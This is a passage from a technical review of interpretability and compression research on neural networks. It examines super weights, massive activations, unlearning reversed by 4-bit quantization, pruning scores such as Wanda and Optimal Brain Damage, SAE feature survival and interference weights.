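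*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed this for five models. In OLMo-1B, removing two super weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. Removing the two largest weights from each of five other models had no measurable effect, which the paper presents as evidence that the phenomenon is not universal. But Yu and colleagues had located super weights from spikes in the activations, not by size, so the null results show only that size is a poor guide to finding them. Those five models may still have super weights elsewhere.

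### Content or a constant

The argument from sensitivity implies that the super weight is the most important part of Llama-7B, ahead of anything that represents a concept. Yu and colleagues traced its effect through the network and found that it produces a huge activation, which keeps the same position and size through the later layers whatever the prompt. Removing the weight shrank this activation by 75 percent and made the model favour common function words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81 percent. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9 percent.

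Other researchers call such values massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that these values stay largely constant whatever the input and act as bias terms, which are fixed numbers added to a computation. A constant gives later layers no information about the text. Replacing a perfectly constant value with its average would change nothing, whereas replacing it with zero breaks the model. The damage from zeroing therefore shows that the network needs a nonzero value there, but not that the value represents anything.

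Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how the constant is used. Before each attention or MLP block, the model rescales the residual-stream vector h to a standard length:

h → √d · h / ‖h‖,

where d is the number of dimensions. Suppose d is 4,096, one coordinate is 1,000, and the others are about 1. After rescaling, the large coordinate is about 64 and the others are about 0.06. The token's vector is now almost the same whatever the others represented, and the attention heads can use it as a fixed reference point. Many heads direct surplus attention to such tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, the spike first appears in the MLP of the second layer, where Yu and colleagues had located that model's super weight. It persists until an MLP near the end writes a similar value with the opposite sign and cancels it. A representation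 that survives nearly the whole network can thus be little more than a constant.

A trained model may depend on its massive activations even though language modelling in general doesn't require them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that a different normalisation scheme suppresses them without making the model worse at predicting text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations do not form in models with explicit, trainable bias parameters. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest activation was 17,536 in the ordinary version of the small model Pythia-410M and 378 in a version with gates on its attention outputs.

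So the extreme values seem mainly to keep the computation in its normal range, but this may not hold for everything in this group. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the huge activation, they recovered only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight does something else as well. Also, the evidence for constancy concerns massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens, whereas the outlier dimensions that Dettmers and colleagues studied affected about 75 percent of token positions in larger models.

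Weights that easily break a model when changed are not necessarily useful for teaching it a task. This is further evidence that a sensitive weight need not be a good place to look for specific behaviour. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on science questions while allowing only the highest-ranked extreme weights to change. Accuracy fell from 61 percent to about 25 percent, which is chance, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy to 64 percent, though they ran this control only once.

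### Knowledge that returned after rounding

Rounding can also reverse an effect of training. Unlearning methods train a model further, instead of retraining it from scratch, so that it stops reproducing certain material, such as copyrighted books. Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights of unlearned models to test whether the material was gone.

In one experiment, they started with a model fine-tuned on the Harry Potter novels. To remove the novels, they trained it to assign lower probability to the correct continuations, while penalising changes in its predictions on related fan-wiki pages. They then measured how much the model's continuations of passages overlapped with the real text, and how well it answered questions about the fan-wiki material. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

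| Model | Overlap with novels, full precision | Overlap with novels, 4 bits | Fan-wiki answers, full precision | Fan-wiki answers, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| The same model after unlearning | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |

At full precision, the unlearned model looked like one that had never trained on the novels. After 4-bit rounding, it could reproduce much of their text again. Rounding to 8 bits did not have this effect, with an overlap of 12.4. The bottom row is a control, which shows that rounding doesn't make a model recite novels it was not fine-tuned on. Unlearning had also damaged the model's fan-wiki answers as a side effect, and rounding reversed this damage, bringing the score almost exactly to that of the rounded original.

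Across the unlearning methods that tried to preserve other abilities, models retained on average 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit rounding. Two more sophisticated rounding methods gave similar results. Models unlearned by gradient ascent without any attempt to preserve other abilities recovered none of the targeted knowledge after rounding, but they could no longer answer questions on any topic.

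Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning methods use small learning rates, typically 10⁻⁵ or below, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the original training of Llama 3 8B. The weights therefore stay close to their original values, and most round to the same grid points as before. The step at 4 bits is 16 times as large as at 8 bits, so rounding erases far more of the changes. Their claim that a change must exceed the step to register is too strong, because a weight near a rounding boundary can cross it with a tiny change. But if the changes are small enough compared with the step, very few weights will cross, and rounding will move those that do much further than unlearning did.

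This is good evidence that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The rounding procedure doesn't use the text of the novels, so anything the rounded model can reproduce from them must have been recoverable from the unlearned model's weights.

It also shows how inferring importance from survival can mislead. The knowledge survived rounding and the suppression did not, so ranking the two by robustness would make the suppression look unimportant. Yet at full precision, the suppression largely determined whether the model recited the novels. It was fragile because the weight changes that produced it were small.

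As expected, larger weight changes make unlearning survive quantization. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the modules with the largest gradients on the material to forget. In one version of the experiment above, this gave an overlap with the novels of 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. Side effects varied, and with a different constraint the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

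### Small updates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, also tends to make small weight changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this training changes only a small share of the weights, even when it can update all of them. The changed weights therefore seem to show where the new behaviour is.

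*The Path Not Taken* (2025) attributes part of this apparent sparsity to low-precision arithmetic. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which is a grid whose spacing grows with the size of the weight. Between 1/64 and 1/32, neighbouring values are 1/8,192 apart, or about 0.00012, so a weight of 0.02 must drift by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. If each training step moves the weight by 0.000001 in the same direction, this takes about 60 steps. If the optimiser adds each update directly to the 16-bit value, the value never changes, because each update is rounded away. A count of unchanged weights therefore includes many whose updates were too small to change the stored value.

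If the finished model runs in bfloat16, most of its weights are identical to the earlier model's, and the few that differ account for the entire difference in behaviour. The sparsity is therefore real, but the precision explanation undermines the inference that reinforcement learning selected those weights because they have a special role. The unchanged weights also contribute to the new behaviour, since they still do most of the computation that the changed ones adjust.

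Measurements of whole weight matrices also suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights only slightly. *The Path Not Taken* examined models trained this way to use tools and hold multi-turn conversations. The training changed what the models did, but the singular values of their weight matrices, which describe how strongly each matrix amplifies its main directions, stayed nearly the same, and the main directions rotated only slightly.

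### How much precision a solution needs

One way to measure a network's complexity is to find how coarsely its weights can be rounded before the loss rises too far. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models with redundant parameters, has a related measure called the local learning coefficient (LLC). Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connected the two in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.

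Let w* be the trained weights, and consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this region:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, and it matters more than the constants c and m. With a single weight and an excess loss of w², the region extends √ε in each direction, so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the region extends ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, these distances are 0.01 and 0.1, so the solution with the smaller λ tolerates ten times as much error in the weight. For an ordinary quadratic bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2, and a weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

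Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ with noise. Starting from w*, they repeatedly take a small step downhill and add random noise, while a spring-like penalty keeps the weights close to w*. This samples weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the loss, nβ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and γ is the strength of the spring. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by nβ:

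λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*)).

For the ordinary bowl, ignoring the spring, each weight adds exactly 1/2 to the LLC, however steep the bowl is in that direction. The sampler moves less in steep directions, which cancels the effect of the steepness. This distinguishes the LLC from the curvature-based scores that some pruning methods use.

To relate λ to rounding, Urdshals and colleagues ask when a grid cell is small enough to fit inside the low-loss region. Comparing volumes gives a requirement of roughly

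(λ / d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. They tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at several points in training. For each one they found the smallest number of grid values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats, and plotted it against the estimated LLC. Over selected ranges of training, the points lay close to a straight line, with R² of at least 0.98.

That fit is limited evidence for the theory. Both quantities rise during training, and a plot against the training step has a similar shape, so the correlation may partly reflect their common growth. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of grid values, though over a short range a line in one is hard to distinguish from a line in the other. Finally, the theory describes very small ε, and a rise of 0.5 nats is not very small, since it multiplies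 perplexity by 1.65.

Urdshals and colleagues also added random noise to the weights. When the noise was proportional to each weight, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less of it, as expected. The pattern was less clear when the noise was the same size for every weight, probably because the weights change in size during training. They caution that their LLC estimates depend on the sampler's settings and may differ systematically from the true values.

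Even a perfect estimate of λ would not show which part of a network performs a function, because λ is a single number for the whole network, averaged over all the text in the sample. Models that use their parts differently could have the same λ. Researchers have therefore also estimated refined versions of λ for single attention heads. They add noise only to one head's weights, hold the rest of the network fixed, and can restrict the text to one kind, such as computer code. The result indicates how precisely that head's weights must be set for that text. Repeating the estimate during training can show when heads begin to differ from one another.

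A refined coefficient still measures sensitivity, so it can miss a head's function when other parts of the network can do the same job. The separate coefficients also need not add up to the whole network's λ, because changes to two components can sometimes cancel out, and a test that changes only one of them can't detect this.

### SAE features after rounding

Researchers can use SAEs to measure how rounding a model's weights affects individual features. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B but not those of the published SAEs for these models. For every feature active on more than one token in a thousand, Duan computed the correlation between its activations on the same text before and after rounding. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

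| Bits | Average weight error (Gemma) | Features surviving (Gemma) | Features surviving (Pythia) | Change in perplexity (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | 99.1% | 98.3% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 2.4% | 81.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 51.3% | 62.4% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 27.7% | 38.0% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 12.4% | 14.5% | +46.1% |

Features mostly degraded before they disappeared. At 6 bits, almost half of Gemma's features had fallen below 0.9, but none had fallen below 0.5. The share that survives also depends on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80 percent of features survived with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44 percent with a cutoff of 0.95.

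Duan's main point is that many of Gemma's features changed while its perplexity stayed about the same or even improved, so someone who checked only perplexity would miss the changes. One possible reason is that later layers absorb much of the rounding error, as the activation plateaus would suggest. However, Gemma's perplexity before any rounding was 459 on short chunks of Wikipedia text and 46 with longer context, whereas Subramanian and colleagues measured about 12 on the same dataset for two smaller models. Gemma was evidently already predicting this text badly, so an improvement of a few percent is weak evidence that rounding left its abilities intact.

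A feature's peak activation was the best single predictor of whether it survived. In Gemma at 6 bits, 5 percent of the features in the weakest quarter survived, compared with 92 percent in the strongest quarter. This would be expected if rounding adds similar noise to all features and strong signals stand out above it. But a strong signal may have no effect on the output, as in the three-digit adding network, and Duan did not test whether the surviving features affect the model's output more than the others.

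Duan also removed each model's smallest weights until its perplexity roughly matched that of 6-bit rounding. The two methods ranked the features almost identically by damage, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This agreement doesn't solve the problem, because if both methods favour strong signals, they will agree whether or not those signals matter more.

Rounding can also damage some abilities more than others. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes small, heavily rounded models that still write rare words but can no longer define them. It suggests that one imprecise feature may be enough to produce a word, while a definition needs many features at once, and their errors add up. This is still a hypothesis, because testing it would require looking inside the models. If it is right, a model could lose an ability even though each feature involved passes a survival test on its own.

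## Pruning: removing weights by score

Pruning deliberately sets some of a network's weights to zero, which coarse rounding does to the smallest weights as a side effect. Engineers score every weight, set the lowest-scoring ones to zero and leave the rest at full precision. The fraction they remove is called the sparsity. Each scoring rule amounts to a guess about which weights matter, and engineers can test that guess by measuring the pruned network, though the test covers only what they choose to measure.

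### Three scores

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, |w|. It works on smaller networks but poorly on large language models, according to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025). A small weight can have a large effect if the network is very sensitive to it.

Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, estimates the effect itself. Changing a weight by δ changes the loss by about

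gδ + ½hδ²,

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and h is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. In a fully trained network the slope is close to zero. Removing the weight means δ = −w, so the loss rises by about

½hw².

In Optimal Brain Damage, a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a score of 0.5, and a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a score of 0.1. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight, while Optimal Brain Damage would remove the larger one because the estimated damage is a fifth as large.

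Curvature is expensive to compute for billions of weights. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a cheaper score called Wanda,

|w_ij| · ‖x_j‖,

where w_ij connects input j to output i, and ‖x_j‖ is the size of that input over a small sample of text. A weight of 0.05 on an input of size 20 scores 1, and a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5. The input term, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains, protects weights attached to the outlier dimensions that also make rounding difficult.

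Wanda resembles Optimal Brain Damage more than its formula suggests, because both score a weight by the estimated effect of removing it. Removing w_ij changes output i by w_ij·x_j, so the square of the Wanda score is the total squared change in that output over the sample. The score doesn't account for what later layers do with the output, so a weight that only helps to maintain a huge constant can score highly. SparseGPT, the other common method for language models, is also designed to preserve each layer's output, but it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes.

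### Rescaling and interactions

A score should not depend on arbitrary details of how the weights encode the network's function. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If we multiply such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network still computes exactly the same function, even though the magnitudes of those weights have changed by a factor of 100.

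*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) tested how much this matters when choosing which half of a layer's units to keep. It rescaled each unit in a small image classifier by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and compared the choices before and after. With magnitude as the score, 36 percent of the units chosen at least once were chosen both times, compared with about 33 percent for two random choices. Scoring each unit by the variance of its activation times the squared size of its outgoing weights gave identical choices every time.

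Optimal Brain Damage also passes this test, because multiplying a weight by 100 divides its curvature by 10,000, which leaves its score unchanged. Wanda passes too, because an outgoing weight shrinks by the same factor as its input grows, so its score stays the same. Wanda ranks weights only against others that feed the same output, and a neuron's incoming weights all grow by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change either.

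None of these scores accounts fully for interactions between weights. Suppose the loss is (w₁ − w₂)² and both weights are 1. Each weight has a curvature of 2 and a score of 1, and removing either one raises the loss by 1, but removing both leaves the loss at zero. If the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the scores are the same, but removing both weights raises the loss by 4. The two losses differ in their mixed second derivatives, which Optimal Brain Damage ignores. Asiaee measured the equivalent terms for a classifier's units rather than its weights and found that, in blocks of 32 units, the off-diagonal part of the curvature matrix had 85 percent of the norm of the whole matrix.

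### Keeping the answers without keeping the mechanism

Asiaee mainly wanted to know whether a pruned network still works in the same way. One can replace a unit's activation with a constant c, usually its average, instead of setting it to zero. If the unit's outgoing weights are W, adding cW to the next layer's bias has the same effect, so one can remove the unit. The smaller network may be faithful to the original in two separate ways, by giving the same answers and by responding in the same way when someone intervenes on its internal states.

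To test the second claim, Asiaee copied the activations of some retained units from one image's run into another's, making the same swap in the original and reduced networks, and measured how often both chose the same class. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, with 512 units in its last hidden layer, keeping 384 gave 98.1 percent accuracy and 95.2 percent agreement after swaps. Keeping 256 gave 98.0 percent accuracy but only 78.2 percent agreement.

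On ordinary images the retained and removed units probably point to the same digit, so either group may be enough. After a swap, some retained units reflect a different image, while the other half of the original network still reflects the first one. The reduced network has only constants there. The removed units could therefore influence the answer, although accuracy on ordinary images gave no sign of it. (Some of the disagreement may concern combinations of activations that no image produces.)

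Pruning can change the class scores behind a confident prediction considerably without affecting accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. Asiaee proves that if the winning class leads by more than 2ε, and pruning moves no class's score by more than ε, the predicted class can't change. Sometimes accuracy does not distinguish careful pruning from random pruning. When Asiaee removed up to three quarters of the hidden units in the last MLP of a small vision transformer, accuracy before any retraining stayed between 83.2 and 84.6 percent for several selection methods, including random choice, compared with 84.6 percent for the original model.

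### What average accuracy hides

Overall accuracy measures only a network's answers, and it can miss which of them have changed. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers without pruning and 30 more at each of several sparsities, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. The unpruned networks had 76.68 percent accuracy. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the researchers tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the most common answer among the 30 networks at a given sparsity differed from the most common answer among the unpruned networks.

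| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant shift | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| No pruning, 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

The bottom row is a control, because storing weights in 16 bits barely changes the network. At a 5 percent significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes should appear to shift by chance, and two separately trained groups of networks will disagree on some images even without pruning. The figures for 30 percent sparsity are therefore close to what chance would give. The figures for 90 percent sparsity are far above that level, although accuracy falls by only four points.

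Hooker and colleagues conclude that rounding does less uneven harm than pruning, but they compare 8-bit rounding with 90 percent sparsity. One of their 8-bit methods had the same 76.46 percent accuracy as pruning to 30 percent sparsity, but it shifted 119 classes while pruning shifted 68. The difference in harm they report may therefore mostly reflect how severe the compression was.

The images whose classification changed after pruning were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only about 40 percent of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images without telling them which were which. Of the affected images, 44 percent required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. The official label was wrong or could not be determined from the image for 20 percent of the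 affected images and 9 percent of the others. So pruning destroys some skill at rare or subtle cases, and probably also some memory of arbitrary labels, which would be little loss.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) pruned models by magnitude and varied the difficulty of a task while keeping its subject the same. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters answered multiple-choice exam questions with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. They could remove the smallest 14 percent of weights without losing accuracy when the prompt had five examples, but not when it had none. Across their experiments, the same pruning reduced performance more on harder versions of a task, and this also held for Wanda and SparseGPT.

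Further training did not repair the damage on hard tasks. Yin and colleagues call this damage irreversible, but they kept the removed weights at zero, so their experiments show that the remaining weights could not compensate for the loss. Their notion of difficulty also mixes several things, because giving fewer examples in the prompt or omitting the source passage makes a question harder and also makes the model rely more on what its weights store.

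In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested recall of stored knowledge separately from use of information in the prompt. They pruned models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, mainly with SparseGPT, and measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by 5 percent of its original value. The limit was 30 to 40 percent of weights for questions that the models had to answer from memory, and 50 to 60 percent when the prompt included a passage with the answer. In a third test, the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the training data, so recalling the real fact could not help, and the limit was 70 percent. The models could still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt with 60 percent of their weights removed.

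Jin and colleagues suggest that a remarkably small set of weights is responsible for learning from the prompt, and that pruning could isolate that set. This goes beyond what they measured. The remaining 40 percent of weights were sufficient after SparseGPT had adjusted them, but a different 40 percent might have worked as well. They also found the same contrast in models that were built smaller rather than pruned. This fits a simpler explanation, that each fact takes up some capacity of its own, whereas one mechanism for copying from the prompt can serve every passage.

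### Curvature, recitation and reasoning

Pruning by scores averaged over many inputs tends to remove weights that matter for only a few of them. Suppose a weight of 0.2 has a curvature of 100 on one input in a thousand and no effect on the others. Removing it raises the loss by 2 on that input, but only by 0.002 on average. A second weight of 0.2 has a curvature of 1 on every input, so removing it raises the loss by 0.02 on each. The second weight's average score is ten times higher, although removing it has only a small effect on any single input.

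In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss curves sharply in different directions for different memorised examples, so each of these directions is nearly flat when averaged over many texts. Directions that many inputs share are moderately curved for each input, so they have the highest average curvature. This helps to explain why high average curvature does not mark the weights that store memorised examples, even though earlier work found that the loss is sharply curved around those examples.

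To use this, they split weight matrices into components instead of scoring individual weights. For a matrix W, let a be the activations entering it and g the gradients of the loss at its output. They compute

A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ],

and find the eigenvectors of each. An eigenvector v_j of A, with eigenvalue μ_j, is a direction in which inputs tend to be large if μ_j is large. An eigenvector u_i of G, with eigenvalue λ_i, is an output direction to which the loss is sensitive if λ_i is large. The matrix is a weighted sum of the components u_i v_jᵀ, and the average curvature along each is roughly λ_i μ_j. Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the most curvature until they had 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest. Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, this ranking ignores how large each component is in W.

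They applied the edit to MLP matrices in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. They then tested the model on a set of memorised passages, giving it 64 tokens from each. The original model produced the next 48 tokens correctly for 99.9 percent of the passages, and the edited model did so for 3.4 percent. The edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

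| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

This order matches what Jin and colleagues found by pruning individual weights. Accuracy also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78 percent for naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities. The losses in mathematics seem to come largely from calculation. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model's reasoning matched the original's word for word until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

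However, exact recitation is unusually fragile. A model that got each token right with a probability of 93 percent would complete only about 3 percent of 48-token passages without a mistake, and one wrong token can change the rest of the continuation. Slight general damage to the model could therefore explain some of the collapse. A method that kept the largest singular values of a matrix, without measuring curvature, did about as well on the same model, with 3.0 percent recitation and a perplexity of 22.5.

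The experiment on image classifiers avoids the problem of long passages, because each answer is a single label. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with random labels on 10 percent of its images, so that it could fit those images only by memorising them. After the edit, the model gave the memorised label for 3.5 percent of those images, down from 81.6 percent, and the correct label for 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. General damage would not improve accuracy, so the deleted components do seem to have served memorisation here.

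For language models, Merullo and colleagues do not equate flat directions with memorisation, because a precise calculation that few inputs need could produce the same low average. They also do not claim to have erased the memorised text, which may return after further training or other changes, as the Harry Potter passages did after rounding.

How researchers measure curvature also matters. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures curvature with respect to the input rather than the weights, in models that generate images. During training, curvature on new images separates from curvature on training images when the model starts to memorise. But the curvature at an individual image does not indicate how often the model copies that image.

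### Which SAE features survive

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*, 2026) applied the argument from survival to features of pruned language models. They pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by magnitude and with Wanda, at sparsities up to 60 percent. For each version, they trained new SAEs on activations from a middle layer. They counted a feature of the original model as surviving if its direction and a direction from the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

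They divided the original features into fifths by how often each feature was active. The table shows survival in the rarest and most frequent fifths, and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rarest features surviving | Most frequent features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude 30% | 64.2 | 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda 30% | 64.2 | 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
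| Gemma 3, magnitude 50% | 64.2 | over 1,000,000 | 22.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda 50% | 64.2 | 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2, magnitude 30% | 410 | 2,359 | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2, Wanda 30% | 410 | 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama, Wanda 30% | 17.7 | 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama, magnitude 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama, Wanda 50% | 17.7 | 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |

Rare features survived better in all of these conditions. In 11 of 17 conditions overall, survival fell with every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features are vulnerable because they rely on weights that many other features share, while rare features rely on more specialised weights. They describe pruning as a form of implicit feature selection.

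The perplexities make this hard to accept as evidence about function. After Wanda removed half of Gemma 3's weights, the model could no longer predict text, yet almost two thirds of its rarest features survived. At 30 percent sparsity, Wanda preserved more of Gemma 3's features than magnitude pruning did (67 against 52 percent) but left the model with much higher perplexity. Wanda also gave higher perplexity on Gemma 3 at 20 and 40 percent, although Borobia and colleagues write that it consistently performed better. Gemma 2's perplexity was 410 before any pruning, which they attribute partly to the short context they used.

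Borobia and colleagues' method of identifying surviving features also has a problem. When they trained two SAEs on the same model with different random seeds, only 1 to 4 percent of features matched, yet 50 to 80 percent matched between the original and lightly pruned models. They take this gap as a sign that the matches reflect real structure. But they used seed 0 as the reference throughout, so the SAEs for the original and pruned models probably started from the same random directions. Directions that training barely moved would then match regardless of how pruning changed the model. Their SAEs update mainly the 64 features that are active on a given token, so rare features receive fewer updates and should stay closer to where they started. This could produce the pattern in the table even if pruning affected rare and frequent features equally. Matching SAEs trained with different seeds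 across the two models would test this.

Borobia and colleagues then tested whether the surviving features affected the model's predictions more. They took the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, zeroed one feature at a time in the SAE's output, and put the reconstruction back into the model. They measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions, averaged over 64 prompts. The last column gives the share of variance in the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct.

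| Model | KL, surviving features | KL, lost features | Variance missed by SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, original | 0.695 | 0.696 | 36.7% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda 30% | 0.268 | 0.266 | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2, original | 0.907 | 0.896 | 40.9% |
| Gemma 2, Wanda 30% | 0.684 | 0.686 | 40.2% |
| Llama, original | 0.497 | 0.498 | 35.6% |
| Llama, Wanda 30% | 0.565 | 0.566 | 37.3% |

The two groups had almost the same effect, and Borobia and colleagues conclude that survival does not predict causal importance. That is plausible, but this test would probably have missed a difference if there were one. It compares the untouched model with a model that differs in two ways, because it lacks one feature and uses an SAE reconstruction that misses over a third of the variance. Removing one of the 9,216 features in Gemma 3's SAE should not normally move the predictions by 0.7 nats, so most of that shift is probably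 reconstruction error, which is the same for both groups. If reconstruction error accounted for about 0.690 nats, surviving features could add 0.001 and lost features 0.005, a fivefold difference, and the totals would still agree to within 1 percent.

The pruned models give some support to this reading. After pruning, the KL fell in both Gemma models and rose in Llama, and the variance the SAEs missed did the same. Borobia and colleagues suggest instead that pruning spreads information over more features in the Gemma models. Three models are too few to decide between these explanations, and the changes in KL and missed variance are not proportional. A better control would compare the reconstruction with and without the feature, so that both sides include the reconstruction error. Until someone runs it, the similar values of 0.695 and 0.696 are very little evidence about whether surviving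 features matter more.

### Effective weights and helpful weights

A weight can also affect the output without serving any purpose. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson distinguished a weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes a model's predictions, from its helpfulness, which is whether it improves them.

The three researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, trained a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They calculated its virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another. For example, multiplying one token's input vector by another token's output vector gives how much the first token's presence raises the second's score, or logit, as the next token. They did this for tokens, positions and the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the MLP.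 The model has about 331 million virtual weights, all products of the same 2.9 million parameters, so training can't set each one independently, and some will be large by accident. Turner and colleagues call the useless or harmful ones interference weights.

They give an example from ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model reads in pieces. After "IN", the correct next token is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect.

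For a virtual weight w that acts directly on the logit of an output token, effectiveness is

½w² · E[s²p(1 − p)],

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the output token. This is Optimal Brain Damage again, with the curvature of the KL divergence in place of the curvature of the loss. It estimates how far the predictions would move without the weight. If the source has an activity of 1, a weight of 1 acting on a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125. A weight of 4 acting on a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores only 0.0008, because other contributions have already made that token implausible. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

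A weight's helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss on average, and it is negative if removal improves the model. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so telling whether it helps overall takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues estimated helpfulness over a billion tokens for a random sample of 7,765 weights. Of these, 47.6 percent were helpful on average and 12.7 percent had no effect. But the helpful weights' total effect was about 13 times that of the harmful ones.

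The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful. In each family of virtual weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so a sensitivity test could not separate them. Raw size was a worse guide to whether a weight was helpful, since helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

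Turner and colleagues then pruned the virtual weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 percent raised the loss, originally 3.38 nats, by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Pruning by size raised the loss much more at every sparsity. This supports effectiveness as a score, but the original transformer can't be pruned this way, because changing one of its parameters changes many virtual weights at once.

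Like any score for single weights, effectiveness can still rate weights as important when their effects cancel. One transcoder feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from a token's position in the text. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant value. This resembles the example of (w₁ − w₂)², where each weight looks important but removing both does nothing.

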